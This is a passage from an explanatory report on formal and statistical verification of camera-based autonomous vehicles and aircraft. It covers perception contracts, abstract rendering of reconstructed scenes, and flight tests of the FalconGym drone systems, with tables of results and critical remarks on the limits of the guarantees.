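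The team tested the contracts on new images by simulating 800 drives of 20 seconds each. With r = 1, the contracts correctly classified about 99.9% of estimates as harmless or harmful in safe regions, and 80% to 89% in unsafe ones. For the crop robot, the figures were 100% and 83% to 99%. Astorga and colleagues also call this measure precision, but unlike the 2022 measure, it counts correctly rejecting a harmful estimate as a success. It therefore does not give the share of estimates that satisfied the contract, which is what the theorem's fourth condition is about.

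They also compared contracts with the 2022 method on the lane-tracking car at constant speed, with r = 1:

| | Contracts, 2 features | Contracts, 4 features | Approximate abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 93.7 s | 97.6 s | 5.3 s |
| Harmless training estimates accepted, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.68% |
| Harmless training estimates accepted, unsafe regions | 100% | 100% | 50.94% |
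| Precision on new images, safe regions | 99.90% | 99.89% | 96.44% |
| Precision on new images, unsafe regions | 96.40% | 96.61% | 56.83% |

The older method was much faster and gave a result everywhere, but in unsafe regions its balls left out about half of the harmless estimates.

Checking an estimate against a contract takes about 0.003 seconds, which is fast enough to do while the car is moving. However, the check needs the car's true position, so it works only in places with extra sensors that measure it.

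### Finding safe conditions for landing

In the lane-tracking experiments, the team chose the roads and lighting in advance. For aircraft landing, it instead searched for conditions in which the system would be safe. A system's operating design domain is the range of conditions, such as light and weather, in which it should work.

The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point, at a height of 120 m, and descends at 10 m/s along a 3-degree slope. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into a position. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm works as follows:

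1. Sample aircraft states and lighting conditions, and run the perception module on the resulting images.
2. Fit a function that predicts the estimate for each state, and a radius around it large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
3. Use Verse to calculate whether the aircraft stays in a narrowing approach corridor if the estimate may be anywhere within that radius.
4. If the aircraft might leave the corridor, split the set of starting states, remove lighting conditions that cause large errors, and return to step 2. If it is certain to leave, report a counterexample.

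The radius here comes from the network's errors, whereas Hsieh and colleagues had taken it from the controller's tolerance.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a contract that contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates, and the calculated reachable set lay within the corridor. The algorithm removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, on a scale where 1 is normal. It also removed some with nearly normal light and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare hid the points on the runway. At the same sun angles, the system worked reliably with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim ambient light.

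The team then simulated landings with the actual perception software. All 30 landings in the accepted conditions stayed in the corridor, while eight out of ten in the rejected conditions left it. In the 30 successful landings, about 98.6% of some 30,000 estimates satisfied the contract. An average of about 14 estimates per landing did not, so the proof's assumption failed during these runs. One of the 30 landings left the calculated reachable set but stayed in the corridor.

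The results were similar for a drone flying through gates in a simulated laboratory. The contract contained only 72.4% of the sampled estimates. All 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions met the requirement, while 19 of the 20 flights outside those conditions violated it.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replaced the corridor with a stability requirement. A Lyapunov perception contract gives a set of estimates for each state, with two properties:

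- Conformance: in every condition in the operating design domain, the perception module's estimate belongs to the set.
- Correctness: whichever estimate in the set the controller receives, a Lyapunov function decreases until the system reaches a target region.

If both hold, the aircraft is certain to approach its planned path, which is a stronger result than avoiding a set of bad states. The Lyapunov function for landing is

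V = ½|x|² + 5[(1 − cos φ) + (1 − cos θ) + (1 − cos ψ)],

where x is the error in position and φ, θ and ψ are the errors in roll, pitch and yaw. The target region is V ≤ 6.48, which keeps the position error to at most 3.6 m. The team divided the states into a fine grid and used a program called CROWN to calculate an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each cell. If the bound is not negative everywhere outside the target region, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions and fits a new contract.

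The team applied the method to simulated images and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with varying brightness and snow. For both, the team found contracts and a corresponding range of conditions in which the landing system would be stable. These ranges had irregular shapes, so separate limits on each factor would not describe them accurately.

Li and colleagues state a theorem that the algorithm outputs a Lyapunov perception contract. But the stability result requires all estimates to conform, and the sampling step guarantees only that, with high probability, a chosen share of them do.

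### Public claims and later statements

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* brought the work to a wider audience in January 2024. Mitra told the magazine that people "carry out tests until they've exhausted their resources and patience". The article made the same argument against relying on tests that his thesis had made. It also reported that Mitra and his colleagues can provide guarantees and had proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft.

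The papers show only that a controller is safe if its perception module meets its contract. The lane-tracking car did not meet this condition everywhere. Evidence that a module meets its contract still comes from testing, but the tests can now check individual estimates against a precise standard instead of evaluating whole journeys.

Mitra made a similar qualification in the article, saying that the team could give "a statistical guarantee" of whether, and to what degree, a network would stay within the required bounds. Such a guarantee assumes that the system will meet the same mix of conditions that the team sampled, a limitation Li and colleagues had listed in 2023.

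Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues were more explicit in a survey the following year, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2025). They write that tools for verifying neural networks cannot prove that a network meets a perception contract, because the contract refers to the ground truth and the network receives only the image. They add that guarantees built from stored data are valid only while the system stays in a narrow operating design domain, and that simulated images may not reflect the conditions the system will meet.

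Peper, Miao and colleagues, including Mitra, address that last problem in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). They represent a vision-based system as an imprecise Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state may be uncertain. They use such models to calculate safety guarantees and to measure how far those guarantees apply to the real world.

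Two companies had also taken an interest in perception contracts. One was the aerospace company Sierra Nevada, which Quanta Magazine reported was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Illinois in the News' *How to guarantee the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2024), a University of Illinois summary of the article, said instead that the work would "soon" help land drones. Sierra Nevada Corporation's *NASA ULI Aviate Seminar Brief* (2023), a set of slides for a NASA seminar, had described the difficulty of tracking a moving deck through the unpredictable air behind a ship. The company also wanted to use cameras and machine learning instead of GPS for aerial refuelling, but had concerns about safety and verification.

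Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's AI chief technologist, told Quanta that in simulations, Mitra's algorithm had improved an aircraft's alignment before landing. Boeing planned to use the systems to land an experimental aircraft later in 2024.

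## Bounding what the camera sees, and flight tests, 2024 to 2026

Perception contracts still relied on testing for one step, because nobody had a mathematical model of which images a camera would produce from each position. Two techniques for reconstructing a real scene from photographs now provide one. Each produces a program that calculates the colour of every pixel for any camera pose (position and orientation). Mitra's group has used these programs to prove facts about perception and to train small aircraft to fly by camera.

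### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

A Gaussian splat represents a scene as a collection of blobs, often hundreds of thousands. Each blob is a three-dimensional Gaussian with a centre, shape, colour and opacity. To render a pixel, the program projects the blobs onto the image plane, calculates how strongly each one covers the pixel, sorts them by depth and blends their colours.

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, stores the scene in a neural network instead. The network returns a colour and an opacity for any point in space and any viewing direction. The program follows a ray from the camera through the pixel, queries the network at regular intervals along it and blends the results.

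The blending formula is the same for both. If aᵢ is the effective opacity of the i-th blob or point from the front, and cᵢ is its colour, the pixel's colour is

a₁c₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂c₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃c₃ + …

Each term is dimmed by everything in front of it.

### Abstract rendering

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, used these formulas to bound every image that a camera could produce from a range of poses. Earlier work by P. Habeeb and colleagues had done this for scenes made of triangles, but only for cameras that move without turning. The new method works as follows:

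1. Divide the range of camera poses into small intervals.
2. For each interval, find linear upper and lower bounds on the result of every operation in the rendering program. CROWN, the program that the group also used for Lyapunov perception contracts, does this for common operations such as multiplication.
3. Combine the bounds into an abstract image, which gives the lowest and highest possible value of every pixel.
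4. Use CROWN again to carry these bounds through the neural network. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network correctly classifies every image from that interval.

CROWN had no good way to bound three of the rendering operations, so the team developed its own.

Sorting is one of them. Suppose two white blobs have effective opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 and lie at depths x and x + 1, where x is between −1 and 1. The first blob is always in front, so the pixel's brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But a simple interval method records only that the first depth is between −1 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so the method has to allow for either blob being in front. After sorting, each place in the list could hold an opacity anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. Bounding the two places separately allows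 both to be 0.5 or both 0.8, and gives a brightness between 0.6 and 1.2.

Ji and colleagues replaced sorting with comparisons between pairs. An indicator I(dᵢ − dⱼ) equals 1 if blob j is in front of blob i, and 0 otherwise. The fraction of blob i's light that reaches the camera is then the product, over all j, of

1 − aⱼ I(dᵢ − dⱼ).

This gives the same colour as sorting. In the example, the depths differ by 1 whatever x is, so both indicators are certain and the bound is exactly 0.9. In a real scene, some indicators remain uncertain, so the bounds have some width.

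The blending formula causes a similar problem, because each opacity appears in many terms. A higher a₁ brightens the first term and dims all the others. A method that bounds the terms separately can use a high a₁ in one term and a low a₁ in the next, although a₁ has only one value in any real image. The team solves this by working from back to front, starting with black and, at each point, replacing the colour so far, p, with aᵢcᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)p.

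The paper's example has five points and a single colour channel. From front to back, the colours are 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the opacities, each uncertain by 0.1 either way, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. Starting from the back, the possible range of p is 0 to 0.10, then 0.56 to 0.73, 0.73 to 0.85, 0.84 to 0.94 and finally 0.826 to 0.926. The standard formula gives a much looser range of 0.780 to 1.029. A test with 10,000 random samples gave 0.831 to 0.922, slightly narrower than the true range because random samples rarely reach the extremes.

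The back-to-front method needs a fixed order, which points along a NeRF ray always have. Blobs keep their order when the camera moves without turning, but turning the camera can change which blob is in front.

The third operation is inverting the matrix that describes a blob's projected shape. The usual formula divides by the determinant, which gives loose bounds when the determinant is uncertain. The team instead used a Taylor series around a fixed matrix. In a two-by-two example, this reduced the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 found by sampling.

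### How tight the bounds are

To measure tightness, the team calculated the distance between each pixel's upper and lower colour bounds. A gap of 0 means the colour is certain, and a gap of 1.73 means it could be anything from black to white. For comparison, they rendered 50 sample images per interval. Sampling can miss extreme images, so it underestimates the gap, while abstract rendering overestimates it.

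| Scene and camera movement | Mean gap, splat | Mean gap, NeRF | Mean gap, sampling | Time, splat and NeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego model, turn of 0.1 radians | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 22 and 25 min |
| Chair, turn of 0.1 radians | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 17 and 20 min |
| Pine trees, move of 2 m | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 4.1 and 4.9 min |
| Pine trees, move of 10 m | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 24 and 28 min |
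| Airport, roll of 0.03 radians | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 30 and 43 min |

The NeRF bounds for the chair match the sampled gap, but for the pine trees with a 2 m move, both methods give a gap about four times the sampled one. The abstract mentions an over-approximation error of up to 3%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. In several scenes the largest gap was 1.73, so for at least one pixel the bounds ruled out no colors. The images were small, from 50 × 50 to 160 × 160 pixels.

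The team then tested a ResNet image classifier on views from a camera circling an object. In the table, "correct in samples" is the share of intervals where sampling found the classifier correct, and "certified" is the share where the bounds proved it correct.

| Object and scene type | Intervals | Correct in samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splat | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 hours |
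| Car, splat | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 hours |
| Truck, splat | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 hours |
| Airplane, NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car, NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 hours |

The true share lies between the two percentages. For the truck, about 40% of the circle is undecided, even though each interval covers less than 0.006 degrees. Views that showed more of the object, such as the side of the airplane, were easier to certify.

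Another test is closer to what a perception contract requires. A network estimated the camera's position relative to an object, and the team tried to prove that the error stayed within 20% of the true value. For a truck in a NeRF scene, they certified 70.0% of the intervals, while 75.1% were correct in samples. For an airplane in a splat scene, the figures were 23.3% and 52.4%. Each certificate covers every pose in an interval, so it could replace some of the testing on which perception contracts depend. The team has not yet used such certificates to prove that a vehicle steering by camera is safe, and Ji and colleagues list vision-based control as future work.

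The certificates also assume that the reconstructed scene matches reality. For the airport splat, the paper reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.83 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 11% of the full brightness range. The bounds do not include this error. They also treat each pixel independently, so an abstract image includes pixel combinations that no camera could produce, and these may cause a network to fail certification.

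In 2026 another group avoided reconstruction by using flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings. The object's geometry determines how it looks from each pose, and the group used this to train pose estimators with certified error bounds. A separate certified network detects the object in cluttered scenes. The guarantee holds only when such an object is in view, whereas abstract rendering can handle any scene with good enough photographs.

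### Sets that probably contain the truth

Perception contracts start from the true value, but a controller in flight has only an estimate and needs a bound on the true value. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a neural network to provide this bound. Their inverse perception contract takes the vehicle's state and an estimate and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value.

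The training data are estimates with known true values. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value, and also large ellipsoids, since one that covered the whole room would never miss but would be useless. A theorem limits how often the ellipsoids miss on new data from the same distribution. With N training samples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2Nε²):

miss rate ≤ training loss + (12L/α)√(p/N) + ε.

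Here p is the number of parameters in the network, N is the number of training samples, L measures how sensitive the output is to the parameters, and α is a training setting. The network had more than 9,000 parameters and 5,000 training samples, so √(p/N) is greater than 1. Unless L/α is very small, the theorem allows any miss rate up to 100%, so the main evidence about the miss rate comes from the tests.

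In the team's tests, a quadcopter had to use its camera to find a landing pad with a printed marker. Most of the error arose because the camera images lagged behind the measurements of the quadcopter's own position. With the same camera buffer as in training, the ellipsoid meant to contain the pad's true position missed it 0.19% of the time. (The paper mentions about 300 measurements per test, but a nonzero rate this low would need more than 500.) When the team increased the buffer from one to five, which made the images lag more, the miss rate rose to 11.05%.

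When landing, the quadcopter shut off its motors only if the ellipsoid fitted inside a 10 × 10 × 5 cm box. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that used only its first estimate failed in nine. If the ellipsoid contains the pad's true position, the quadcopter is certain to stop within the target area. But the measurements are not guaranteed to improve enough for it to land.

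### Guarantees for a new environment

The jump from 0.19% to 11.05% shows how quickly a statistical guarantee can fail when conditions change. Peper and colleagues addressed this with an interval Markov decision process, a kind of imprecise model that divides the possible states into cells and gives a range for the probability of each estimate in each cell. The method has three steps:

1. Abstraction: place the system in every cell, record its estimates and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each one. The vehicle's known controller and motion determine which cells it can enter next.
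2. Verification: use PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, to find the lowest probability of meeting the requirement that the intervals allow. Call this 1 − β.
3. Validation: collect estimates in the new environment and use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that its true values lie within the intervals. Call this 1 − γ.

The system in the new environment therefore meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − β, and this bound holds with confidence 1 − γ.

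In a synthetic test, an agent had to reach a target without hitting two barriers, using noisy estimates of the target's position. From the starting corner, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69, and the agent succeeded in every simulated run under the same conditions. The confidence 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four sets of data from the original environment, and zero for ten environments in which the estimates had a large bias. The actual success rate in those ten was between 2.5% and 50.5%. The team excluded smaller biases because it could not say whether they should count as a different environment, so the test did not cover the harder cases.

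The other test was a standard control problem called Mountain Car, in which a car has to build momentum to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy images. PRISM guaranteed success with probability 0.9991 from two reported states, but in both, the car was already close to the goal and moving at or near top speed.

The reported values of 1 − γ are weaker than the theorem requires. The team calculated a separate confidence for each cell and used the median, because cells with little data had very low values. The model could therefore be wrong in almost half of the cells without lowering the median. The method is also hard to scale. Mountain Car has only two state variables, yet its model needed 1,008 cells and about 23,000 transitions.

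### Flight tests

The group has also used reconstructed scenes as simulators to train a vision system entirely on rendered images, then flown it on a real aircraft without further training.

*Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Visual Quadrotor Control with Hard Constraints* (Miao, Shen and Mitra, 2025) presented FalconGym, which uses NeRFs of three indoor tracks. To build each NeRF, a person walked around with a camera for about five minutes. A neural controller learned to imitate an expert controller that knew the drone's true position. During training, the team varied the position estimates within the measured range of errors, an idea it took from perception contracts. In the real flights, the controller also received the exact position of the next gate.

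*FalconGym 2.0* replaced the NeRFs with Gaussian splats that users can edit, for example by moving a gate. In *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting*, Miao, Yuceel and colleagues (2025) used the editor to remove all the gates, and the earlier type of controller kept flying the route it had memorised. Their new controller detects the gates in the image and then steers by them. It trains on many two-gate tracks, with extra practice on the layouts where it performs worst.

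*FalconWing* (Miao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a 150 g fixed-wing aircraft that lands using only a camera. A human pilot flew it to about 20 m from the runway, then handed over control. *FalconTrack* (Miao, Gandiboyina and colleagues, June 2026) extended the approach to following objects. The simulator labels its own training images, about 10,000 in 20 minutes, and a quadrotor trained on them followed a model racing car and a gate.

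| System | Task | Result in simulation | Result in real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalconGym | Fly through gates | 100% of gates | 115 of 120 gates in 30 flights |
| FalconGym 2.0 | Fly through gates or follow a moving one | 100% of gates | 69 of 70 gates in 30 trials |
| FalconWing | Land on a runway 2 m wide | 10 of 10 landings | 8 of 10 landings |
| FalconTrack | Follow a car or gate | 100% success | 100% success over five trajectories |

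These success rates come from trials and do not prove safety. For instance, eight successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, based on the same kind of confidence interval that Peper and colleagues use. The gate results also come from repeated flights on a few indoor tracks.

In the FalconGym 2.0 trials with a moving gate, the drone only followed the gate sideways and did not fly through it, for safety reasons. It therefore crossed 59 of 60 gates and followed ten more. The drone's computer was too slow to run both neural networks, so a conventional controller steered it. The FalconWing paper reports an average distance of 41 cm from the runway's centreline, but the eight successful landings in its results table average 51 cm.

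All five FalconGym failures occurred at the same gate, where the team found small visual errors in the reconstructed scene. When they gave the controller a rendered image with these errors instead of a real image from the same pose, its commands changed markedly. A proof about the rendered images, such as one based on abstract rendering, would not have covered the real images from the drone's camera. Peper and colleagues describe the soundness of such reconstructions as an open question.

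The other failures had different causes. In the FalconGym 2.0 experiments, the network sometimes mistook a ladder for a gate, and the control loop ran only eight times a second. Both failed FalconWing landings began with the aircraft pointing steeply down and the video flickering.

FalconTrack's estimates were still rough on real images, with average angle errors of 21 to 30 degrees for the three types of object it recognised. A filter compensated by combining the estimates with a model of how each type of object moves. The filter helped most when the target left the camera's view. A simpler method that steered towards the centre of the detected object succeeded in only 60% of the car trials.

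The National Science Foundation is funding Mitra, Huan Zhang and Shenlong Wang to do further work on certified rendering. The work also covers geometry and video generation. Mitra's other current projects include research for the US Air Force on hybrid systems, a NASA-funded centre for autonomous aircraft, and research for Boeing on control systems that use machine learning.
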